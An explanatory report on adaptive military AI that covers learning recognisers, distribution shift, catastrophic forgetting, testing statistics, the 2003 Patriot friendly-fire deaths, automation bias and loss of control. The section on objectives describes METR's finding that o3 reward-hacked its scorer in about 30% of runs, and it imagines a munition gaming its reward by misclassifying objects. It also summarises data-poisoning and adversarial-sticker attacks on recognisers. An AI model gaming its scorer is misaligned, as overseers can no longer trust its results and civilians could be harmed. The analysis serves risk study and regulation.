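# Adaptive Military AI: Loss of Control and Responsibility for Battlefield Harm

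## What does "fog of war" mean when the weapon itself learns?

Adaptive military AI is software for weapons and military decision-making whose behaviour changes as it learns from data. It may steer a drone, recognise vehicles in a video feed or recommend targets to an officer. The software learns its rules from examples instead of having engineers write out each one, so neither its makers nor its users can always foresee what it will do, and after an accident they may struggle to find out why it did it. This raises concerns about loss of control, which means that the responsible humans can no longer predict, limit or stop what a system does. It also raises the question of who is responsible when a strike kills civilians whom nobody intended to kill.

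The "fog of war" is an old military phrase for not knowing what is happening in battle. It goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, although he never used those exact words. In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, he wrote that three quarters of the things on which a commander must base his action are uncertain. Reports contradict one another, most are false, and fear leads people to exaggerate bad news. The commander he describes lacks knowledge of the enemy and the situation, such as where the other army is, how strong it is and what it intends.

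Historians disagree about how much the image of fog meant to Clausewitz. In *On War Without the Fog* (2001), Eugenia Kiesling argues that fog was not a concept of his own, and she treats problems of information as part of friction, his term for the countless small obstacles that make simple things difficult in war. She has some support from the end of Book One of *On War*, where Clausewitz includes information with danger and physical effort in one "general friction". In the chapter on friction, too, fog is literal weather that keeps a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general.

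The dispute matters for learning weapons because friction also arises on one's own side. Clausewitz warned that an army looks like a machine that is easy to manage, but consists of individuals, each with his own friction. The British officer Lonsdale Hale, who gave the first known military definition of the fog of war in 1896, included a commander's ignorance of his friends as well as of his foes. Uncertainty about one's own forces is therefore an old problem, and so are unreliable weapons. But an armourer could estimate how many shells in a batch would fail to explode, and everyone knew what a working shell did. A weapon with a learned recogniser can do something nobody expected even when none of its parts is broken.

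Clausewitz knew of only one way to reduce friction, an army's long experience of war. That experience is also less effective if the weapon changes, since what a crew learned about its behaviour last week may no longer hold.

Uncertainty about one's own weapon can mean being unable to predict what it will do in an attack or being unable to explain afterwards why it did it. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, treat these as a loss of foreseeability and a loss of explainability. The lawyer Aurel Sari sets out matching requirements in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), arguing that a weapon may take over part of the checking of a target only if the operator can anticipate how it will do so and account afterwards for how it did. Either problem can occur without the other. Testers may know that a recognition system errs in about two cases out of a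 hundred and still be unable to explain a particular error. A good recording may let investigators explain a failure that nobody had foreseen.

People also use the fog of war as an excuse. The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse* criticizes a speaker for applying the phrase to the fire and smoke around a struck target, when Clausewitz meant the limits of human perception: incomplete intelligence, haste, and assumptions that people under pressure mistake for facts. A commander has some justification for this excuse when the enemy has deceived him, but less when the uncertainty comes from a weapon his own side chose, updated and launched.

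### How a system learns

Take a recogniser, the software that assigns labels to the objects in a drone's camera image. At bottom it is a long calculation. The brightness and colour values of the image go in, and a score for each type of object comes out:

score = f(image, parameters)

The parameters are adjustable numbers inside the calculation, often many millions of them. In training, engineers feed the recogniser labelled pictures. A program compares each score with the correct label, adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next pictures. Using the finished calculation on a new image is called inference. Ordinary inference does not change the parameters.

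People still choose the training pictures and labels and set the threshold, for instance that the weapon may treat an object as a rocket launcher only if the score reaches 0.9. But the parameters contain no readable rule about what a launcher is. The recogniser relies on visual features that were associated with launchers in the training pictures, which Sari describes as proxies for the features that matter in law. Retraining changes the parameters, so the same picture of a vehicle might score 0.6 on Monday and 0.92 on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

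These systems fall into three kinds, depending on when the changes happen. A *frozen model* is a trained model whose parameters do not change during use. Sari's example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. In one mode, the bomb compares the view from its seeker with characteristics of target types that it learned before the strike. On that description, the learning ends before the bomb leaves the aircraft. Sari presents the SPICE-250 as a fielded system, so frozen models are documented in service.

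In a *between-mission update*, engineers retrain a model on new data and load it into the system before its next use, which need not take long. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes the usual shortcut, transfer learning, in which engineers take a model already trained on a very large dataset and train it further on a smaller, related one. In the paper's military example, a recognition model for self-driving cars learns to detect military aircraft. Training from scratch required much more time and data at the time. The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed about 40 days and 29 million games against itself.

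The aircraft recogniser illustrates what engineers could do. The technique is easier to document than a named weapon in service whose targeting software receives such updates. It is reasonable to suspect that armed forces use the technique, because it is ordinary and an army at war collects fresh footage every day. Some changes between missions involve no learning. Feldman and colleagues also describe Aegis, a combat system on warships, for which a board of officers and senior crew members prepares packages of automatic behaviour before each deployment. The captain can then activate these packages. Aegis may therefore behave differently on its next voyage, but people have chosen the changes and can read them.

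*In-field learning* changes a system's parameters during a mission, without a human approving each change. Reinforcement learning is one technique that would permit this. The system tries actions, receives a score for each result and adjusts itself to score higher. Feldman and colleagues report its use in simulated environments, games and robot operation. A military example would be a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack) that revised its model of a target after every pass.

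In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns of weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, so that they apply force in ways their users did not foresee. In that warning, the ICRC does not name any weapon in service that does this. Until better evidence appears, in-field learning in weapons is therefore best regarded as researched and suspected rather than confirmed.

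Only the second and third kinds are strictly adaptive, since a model that is never updated keeps its original behaviour. Updating between missions probably deserves the most attention. It needs no scientific advance, and each new version stays fixed during flight, so people could test it first if there were time during the war.

### Autonomy and learning

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to learn, or even contain a computer. The ICRC explains that a sensor picks up heat, movement, weight or some other signal, and the weapon applies force if the signal fits a general target profile. Mines do this without learning anything, and the ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives on hostile radars, compares the emissions it detects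 with a stored library that people compiled.

Official definitions mostly take the same approach. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A UN Group of Governmental Experts has worked on a common description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its chair told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, made clear that a weapon can meet the description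 even if a human has set its target parameters.

This wording is not binding so far. In November 2026 the convention's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some definitions also mix learning with autonomy. France, for example, has reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which comes close to making learning a condition of autonomy.

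Autonomy and learning cause different kinds of ignorance. Whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when, but knows exactly what will set it off. With a learned recogniser, the user may also be unsure what will trigger the weapon. A weapon that is autonomous and also learns combines both uncertainties.

Systems that aren't autonomous can also learn. A *decision-support system*, software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides, can contain as much machine learning as any drone. Sari distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by how the target is selected. A decision-support system informs a human's choice, while an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a human has switched it on. How much this distinction matters depends on what the human actually does. Feldman and colleagues point out that people who work with an automated system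 every day gradually come to trust it, until they leave the matter to the system and turn their attention elsewhere.

### What it means to be responsible

A person can be "responsible" for a harm in several senses. A person bears *moral responsibility* for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it, usually because they could have foreseen and prevented it. *Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. *Criminal liability* is legal exposure to punishment, and *civil liability* is legal exposure to paying compensation.

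One of these can be present without the others. An officer may have to explain a strike to a board of inquiry although he has committed no crime, and the law can require a company to pay for damage even if nobody there deserves blame. Learning systems complicate all four. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), asks states to acknowledge that the technical design of military AI creates new difficulties for transparency and for accountability when violations occur. Philosophers go further and ask whether there can be a *responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for a harm that someone should answer for but for which no human meets the conditions of responsibility.

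### The truck case

In an invented example, an army uses armed drones to hunt rocket launchers, and a private contractor maintains the recogniser on board. One night the contractor retrains it on new footage from the front line and loads the new version into the drones. The next day one of them flies into a sector from which launchers have been firing, and enemy jamming cuts its radio link. The drone continues on its own, as its designers intended. Kwik and Van Engers count the ability to keep working without a link among the main military reasons for automation. The recogniser mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, the drone attacks, and four civilians die.

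Six parties are involved in this invented case:

- the commander, who ordered the mission and chose the sector;
- the operator, who launched the drone and watched its video until the link failed;
- the contractor, the company that built the recogniser and supplied the update;
- the programmer, an employee of the contractor, who selected the footage and ran the retraining;
- the reviewing lawyer, who examined the drone for the state before it entered service, with an earlier version of the recogniser, and found it lawful;
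- the state, which bought the drone and sent it into the war.

None of them wanted to harm civilians, and nobody disobeyed an order. The recogniser was frozen during the flight but had received a between-mission update a few hours earlier. The operator could have called off an attack while the link held, but the drone selected and attacked its target after the link was lost, when no human could intervene.

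The people in the truck case had good grounds for treating rocket launchers as lawful targets under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what an army may attack. But Sari points out that a rule about launchers in general cannot establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The humans had dealt with the general category long before take-off, and they left software less than a day old to identify this particular vehicle.

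## Why is a learning weapon hard to predict?

Many sets of parameters can fit a recogniser's training pictures equally well but produce different results for a new picture. The difference often appears only when conditions change, which for a weapon may be during an attack.

### From a picture to an attack

Suppose that the recogniser in the invented truck case has only three labels: launcher, tank and truck. For each label, the calculation produces a raw number. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1:

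score of a label = e^(raw number of that label) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all labels

If the raw numbers are 4 for launcher, 1 for tank and 1 for truck, the launcher score is 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the drone may attack. If slightly different light raises the number for truck from 1 to 2, the launcher score drops to 0.84 and the drone flies on. A small difference between two pictures can therefore determine whether the drone attacks.

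Because of this formula, a recogniser can also give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training. A combine harvester has no label here, but the scores for launcher, tank and truck must still add up to 1. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare a trained model to a curve that engineers have fitted through known points. The curve still has a value far from any of those points, but it cannot be identified as a guess from the value alone.

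A launcher score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that 91 out of 100 such objects are launchers. Engineers can correct the scores by checking them against results, or add software that flags unfamiliar pictures. According to Stadelmann and colleagues, these methods often require a lot of extra computing and expertise, many existing systems don't use them, and a model that uses them can still give a wrong answer a high score.

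Before anyone uses the recogniser, testers run it on pictures that the engineers kept out of its training. They assume it will do about as well in the field, which is reasonable only if the field looks like the test pictures. If the software only draws a box on an officer's screen, the officer may still notice a mistake. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon containing the same software would like to restrict it to places where it works, but they may not know which mistakes are possible, and nobody may be able to stop an attack that has begun.

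### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that goes together with the right label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the object. MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles, provides a well-measured example. Researchers have used it to compare recognisers for more than 25 years. SAR images are pictures of the ground that a computer builds from radar echoes.

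Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images and tested it on 3,203 others. The network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again on the narrow frame of ground that was left. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

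The ground can help a model identify vehicles only if it looks slightly different around each type, in both the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced the effect to the ground's texture and to the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to the ground's. Researchers had warned about MSTAR's backgrounds as early as 2004, but a score near 99% doesn't show whether the ground contributed to it.

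Blacking out the vehicle proves that the ground alone is enough for a high score. But the vehicle alone was also enough, with a score of 98.5%, so this test does not prove that a network relies on the ground when given the whole image. Finding out what it relies on requires changing the ground.

### New places and new angles

Shaya did this with a newer set, ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. The network learned from images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those two surroundings, but only 22.8% in images from a factory area, a town and a wood. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it is used is called distribution shift.

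When Shaya removed the background from all the images, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore misled the network. But removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, so the vehicles themselves must also have looked different in the radar images. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the first network, which suggests that it picked up even more from the ground.

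Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the number of training images constant and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. The network named 57% of the vehicles correctly when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

Another of Shaya's experiments is directly relevant to updates between missions. The network received training images from a new angle for 30 types of vehicle, but not for the other ten. When the new angle was 45 degrees from the old one, the network recognised those ten types in 9.0% of cases, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from the new angle. It misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the look of the new angle with the vehicles it had seen from there.

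The same thing could have happened in the invented truck case. If the new footage from the front showed many launchers from a low angle and hardly any farm trucks, retraining could have made the weapon more likely to mistake a truck seen from that angle for a launcher. The weapon would then have been more dangerous to farmers, even though the pictures the contractor added were accurate, recent and correctly labelled.

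Shaya's study is a preprint by a single author, and a drone's video camera and a radar collect different data. But other sensors have similar problems. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes large differences within and between public collections of infrared drone footage, because altitude, weather and time of day vary. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that detects drones in thermal images across several collections. Even the best version missed more than 40% of the drones, and it missed more against cluttered city backgrounds and at times of day when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it. The choice of training data affected the results more than the size of the model.

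Armies often cannot collect the right training data in advance. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that was trained on data from forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that repeatedly adjusting a model to do well in one test area may make it worse elsewhere, even in surroundings that the training data covered.

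### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Training improves whatever the engineers measure, which is usually a stand-in for what they want. In a sector with 10 rocket launchers and 1,000 trucks, a recogniser that labels every vehicle a truck is right 99% of the time but never finds a launcher. Engineers know about this problem and can give missed launchers more weight in training, but then the recogniser will mislabel more trucks as launchers. Somebody has to choose the weight, and that choice affects how many trucks the weapon attacks.

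Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the system can affect what the score measures. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of AI research tasks that software scored. In about 30% of the runs, the model raised its score by exploiting the scoring. When given the task of writing a faster program, the model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it.

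METR's model was a general-purpose language model working on programming tasks, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often a weapon would do this, but the same mechanism applies to weapons. Suppose that a loitering munition learned during flight and received a point for every object it destroyed that its own recogniser classified as a launcher. It could collect more points by finding more launchers or by learning to classify other objects as launchers.

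### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data of a road-sign recogniser and labelled them as speed limits. The recogniser then mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed limits, but it read ordinary signs normally, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. The hidden rule remained when the researchers retrained the network for another task, where the sticker reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. An army that retrains somebody else's model could therefore inherit such a rule.

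A large amount of clean training data may not protect a model from a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 poisoned documents in the training text of language models of different sizes. These were enough to compromise models of every size, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Image recognisers may behave differently, but it would be unsafe to assume that thousands of good video clips will cancel out a few bad ones.

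An enemy can fool a trained model with deceptive inputs, without interfering with its training. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign. In 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car, an image classifier misread it as the sign the researchers had chosen. The researchers knew the classifier's parameters, which an enemy would first have to steal or approximate.

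Updates between missions also give an enemy a chance to influence what the weapon learns. If an army retrains it on footage from the front, the enemy decides much of what appears in that footage. The enemy could park mock launchers beside farm buildings for a week, hoping that the next version associates the two. This is an inference from how updates work, and the tactic's success would depend on how carefully people checked the labels.

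### Forgetting after an update

New training changes the same parameters that the old abilities depend on. If the new pictures contain no examples of an old vehicle, nothing in the training stops the recogniser from getting worse at identifying it. Researchers call this loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changed as recognisers learned new vehicles. The work received money from the European Defence Fund and used the ten MSTAR vehicles. Each recogniser first learned four vehicles from plentiful data. It then learned the other six one at a time, from five images each, without access to the earlier images. Most of the older methods began at almost 99% accuracy or higher and ended between 52% and 65%. The paper's own method began at 94.5%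 and ended at 83.6%.

The final figures cover old and new vehicles together, so part of the drop may come from learning the new vehicles badly rather than from forgetting the old ones. A contractor with enough storage can also limit forgetting by mixing old pictures into the new training. *IncSAR* (2024), which describes another method for adding vehicles in stages, reports a drop of only 0.78 percentage points on MSTAR. The risk of forgetting is greatest when an update is hurried and based on a few new images.

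This forgetting may also be hard to notice. Software that finds objects in a picture draws a box around each object and names what is in the box. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) found that the naming part deteriorated rapidly as the researchers trained it in further stages, while the part that draws boxes hardly changed. After an update, an operator could therefore see boxes in the right places but with more of the names wrong.

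### Several learning systems at once

Each drone in a swarm can work as its makers intended while the swarm does something nobody planned. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which found that hidden interactions between systems can create feedback loops, and that machine learning may make these more likely.

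Suppose one drone gives a truck a score of 0.91 for being a launcher and mistakenly reports it as one. A second drone lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 wherever another drone has reported a launcher. It gives the truck a score of 0.8 and confirms the report. Each drone has followed a sensible rule, but the second would not have confirmed the report without the first drone's mistake.

If the systems also learn from one another, they may find new strategies. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes the classic demonstration, a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders scored points for staying out of sight, and seekers scored points for seeing them. Neither side scored points for using the boxes and ramps around them. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with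 ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not foreseen. The seekers could do this because the simulation allowed an agent to push itself along even when its feet were on a box.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) claims that learning weapons could likewise develop strategies their designers did not anticipate. It offers no experiment, and it attributes the danger partly to "grokking", which researchers normally use to mean a sudden late improvement during training. The hide-and-seek result supports the claim better, although those agents needed an enormous number of attempts. A drone with frozen parameters cannot develop a new strategy during a flight, but if it had practised in a simulator, it could use a strategy it developed there that the testers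 had never seen.

### Few launchers, many trucks

A low error rate can still produce mostly wrong alarms. Take the sector with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks again, and assume that the recogniser detects 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers. On average it raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms.

Slightly more than half of all alarms are therefore false. Overall accuracy does not show this, because the recogniser still labels just under 99.0% of the vehicles correctly. That is slightly fewer than the useless recogniser that calls every vehicle a truck.

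Now suppose that a different kind of farm truck raises the recogniser's false-alarm rate by only four percentage points, to 5%. The weapon detects launchers as well as before, but it now produces 50 false alarms, or 84% of all its alarms (50 ÷ 59.5). A crew that checked only whether the weapon found launchers would notice no change.

The proportion of false alarms also depends on where the commander sends the weapon. With 100 launchers and 1,000 trucks, the original recogniser would produce 95 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be false. An army that tests a weapon on a range full of launchers and then sends it into farmland will get a very different proportion of false alarms, even if both error rates stay as measured.

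One remedy is to let the weapon attack only if several video frames agree, but this helps less when the frames are likely to produce the same error. If a single wrong answer is enough to spoil the result, errors accumulate. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that judges about 95% of single images correctly but has a 78.5% chance of at least one error over 30 images. Requiring agreement has the opposite effect. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, three frames would all be wrong only once in a million cases. But consecutive frames show the same truck from almost the same angle in the same light, so if the recogniser errs in the first frame, it will probably err in the next two as well. The true rate could therefore be much closer to 1 in 100.

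Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it causes the system to miss more launchers. Reducing false alarms in the original sector to a tenth of the total without losing any detections would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 truck in 1,000, and someone would have to show that the system had achieved it.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence need a run long enough that a system with failure rate p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

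(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p

To show that fewer than 1 truck in 100 sets off a false alarm, testers need about 300 trucks without a false alarm. For 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000, and for 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. If one false alarm occurs, the number needed for 1 in 1,000 rises to roughly 4,700.

The formula requires independent trials. Three thousand frames of video may show only 30 different trucks, and if each truck looks much the same throughout, the test provides little more evidence than 30 trials would. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

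The trials must also resemble the battlefield. A sample of trucks on a training ground can support a conclusion about similar trucks in similar conditions. In war the enemy influences the conditions and will look for ones that the testers missed, so more trials on the same training ground cannot rule out failures in the field. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), another UNIDIR study, concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people know that they will happen, but not what they will be.

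Retraining also breaks the assumption that the system in use is the one that passed the test, because the 3,000 trials tested the old parameters. A small update may change little, but the forgetting experiments show that it can also change a great deal, and testers cannot tell which has happened without testing again. If each trial is a real flight and a crew manages 20 a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days, while the contractor in the invented truck case had one night.

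Testing on stored pictures is much faster. A computer can run 3,000 of them through a new version in minutes, and a contractor who does this after every update will catch many cases of forgetting. But this test shows little about how the new version handles the new vehicles and places that prompted the update. If engineers keep choosing the version that does best on the same pictures, they gradually fit the recogniser to that test. They need fresh pictures that played no part in the choice, and these may be scarce at the front.

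In-field learning would make testing even harder because each copy would change separately. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, Scherer (2016) imagines an army with 50 weapons of the same model. One has fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. In another city, it destroys a similar house and kills ten civilians. Scherer concludes that soldiers would need to know what their particular weapon had learned as well as how the model works. However, Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed machine-learning system that learns continually.

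The US Department of Defense (2025) states in a guidebook for its testers that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), is that a small change in the input may drastically alter the output, and usually no formal theory guarantees how the model will behave. The legal duty to test a weapon applies even when complete testing is impossible, so testers have to decide which conditions matter most.

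### Predictability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) uses "predictability" and "understandability" to mean much the same as what Kwik and Van Engers call "foreseeability" and "explainability". An AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand.

A swarm whose drones each follow three written rules may be easy to understand but hard to predict, because nobody can work out in advance how all the drones will affect one another. Spazian and colleagues, summarising the study, add that understandability and predictability are not fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the surroundings and on what the user can understand, so a weapon can become less predictable when the army moves it to another country or gives it to a new crew.

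Reliability is also different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can be predictable. A recogniser that always mistakes one model of crane truck for a launcher is unreliable, but a commander who knows about the error can keep the weapon away from building sites. It is harder to guard against a recogniser that fails far less often, but on objects nobody has identified.

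One reply is that armies do not need to predict every output. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), though generally pessimistic, concedes that people can usually predict a physical process without following each atom, and an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing each step. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, likewise treats predictability as a matter of degree, which one could in theory express as a probability within the tasks a weapon was designed for. On this view, a commander who knows that about 10 trucks in 1,000 will set off a false alarm knows enough to decide whether to use the weapon, just as he can use shells without knowing which ones will fail to explode.

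The reply is correct only if the version in use is the one that was tested, in similar surroundings and with a similar mixture of targets and civilians. The weapon must also be used often enough for an average to be meaningful, against an enemy who cannot easily exploit its mistakes. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. A system that defends a ship on the open sea by firing only at fast incoming missiles may come close to this, but a drone that hunts launchers among farms with a recogniser from the night before does not.

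A good test can support predictions about a system that nobody understands. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for stricter rules on weapons, is therefore too broad in its claim that users who do not sufficiently understand a system will also lose predictability. But a good test does not show how far its results extend. In Shaya's first experiment, 99.1% was an excellent prediction for more images of the same kind. Only the blacked-out vehicles gave a reason to doubt that it would hold on different ground. A commander with this kind of partial understanding can tell when to stop relying on the average.

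Shaya derives a simple precaution from the results on viewing angles. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the angles in the training images for each type of vehicle and refer the decision to a human analyst if the gap is large. In the invented truck case, jamming had cut the link to any analyst, so the drone could have applied this precaution only by not attacking.

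## Has adaptive military software escaped human control?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a learning weapon that went beyond the task its users had given it. People have lost control of weapons in other ways, however, and some of those weapons did not learn at all. The phrase "loss of control" covers at least four situations:

- *No contact*: the link to the system has failed or never existed, so nobody can redirect it or call it back.
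- *Too little time*: people could stop the system, but it acts before they can judge whether they should.
- *Supervision in name only*: someone has the time and authority to intervene, but in practice approves whatever the system proposes.
- *Overreach*: the system pursues its objective by means, or against targets, outside its authorised scope.

Only overreach resembles the popular idea of software escaping human control. The other three can occur when a weapon works exactly as designed.

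### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents and killed three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

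The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the British aircraft, a Tornado with a crew of two, was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified it as a hostile anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its rules for self-defence. The Patriot's computer recognised such missiles by criteria that people had programmed into it. These criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working. FlightGlobal reports a suspected power failure, although the equipment appeared normal to the aircrew.

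In this case, humans chose the criteria and the rules for firing, the software classified the jet as a missile, and the crew fired. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal reports that the system was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications equipment, so the term probably means that the crew was still at the controls but had no contact with higher command.

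Official inquiries in two countries confirmed the main facts. No software had learned in the field, so the computer would presumably have labeled the same flight path the same way a week earlier.

The crew also had very little time. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database calls the shot a "split-second decision" by an inexperienced crew. Some invented numbers show why air defence leaves so much to computers. If a radar detects a missile 12 km away that is flying at 600 metres per second, the crew has

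12,000 ÷ 600 = 20 seconds

until impact, and less in practice, because its own missile needs time to get there. If it takes eight seconds to check an alarm, the crew can check two. When five missiles arrive together, it must let the computer decide about the other three or risk being hit.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. MIT Technology Review quotes the task force as saying that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Patriots appear to have shot down only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole invasion, while the US alone had 40 batteries deployed and friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace. When enemy missiles are so few,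 false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms.

The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes, whose crews were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told the batteries to hold their fire. A battery crew in that position can stop its own missile but lacks the information to know that it should.

### Supervision in name only

Air-defence crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to question the computer. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing from that July. For 12 years the army had trained Patriot control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". An officer who has lost these skills can still refuse to fire, but has little basis for doing so.

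*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answer.

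Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and participants' confidence also had an effect.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results don't show how often a trained crew would defer to its computer. The experiment also predates the current generation of AI systems, which people may trust more or less. Horowitz and Kahn did not test short introductory courses on AI, but their results suggest that a little knowledge may produce the most misplaced trust. That is a concern for armies that give operators such courses and assume that any training is better than none.

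Human supervision is real only if the operator rejects a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. In the sector from the previous chapter's calculation, the recogniser raised an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. An operator who approves 95% of both lets through about 9 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so slightly more than half are still false, as they were without the operator. An operator who instead rejects eight of the ten false alarms and a tenth of the correct ones lets through about 8.6 correct alarms and 2 false ones, which reduces the share of false alarms to 19%.

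An army can measure how well operators check the software's alarms only if it later learns which alarms were false. Approval rates alone are weak evidence, since a high rate could mean that the software is very good or that the operator has stopped looking.

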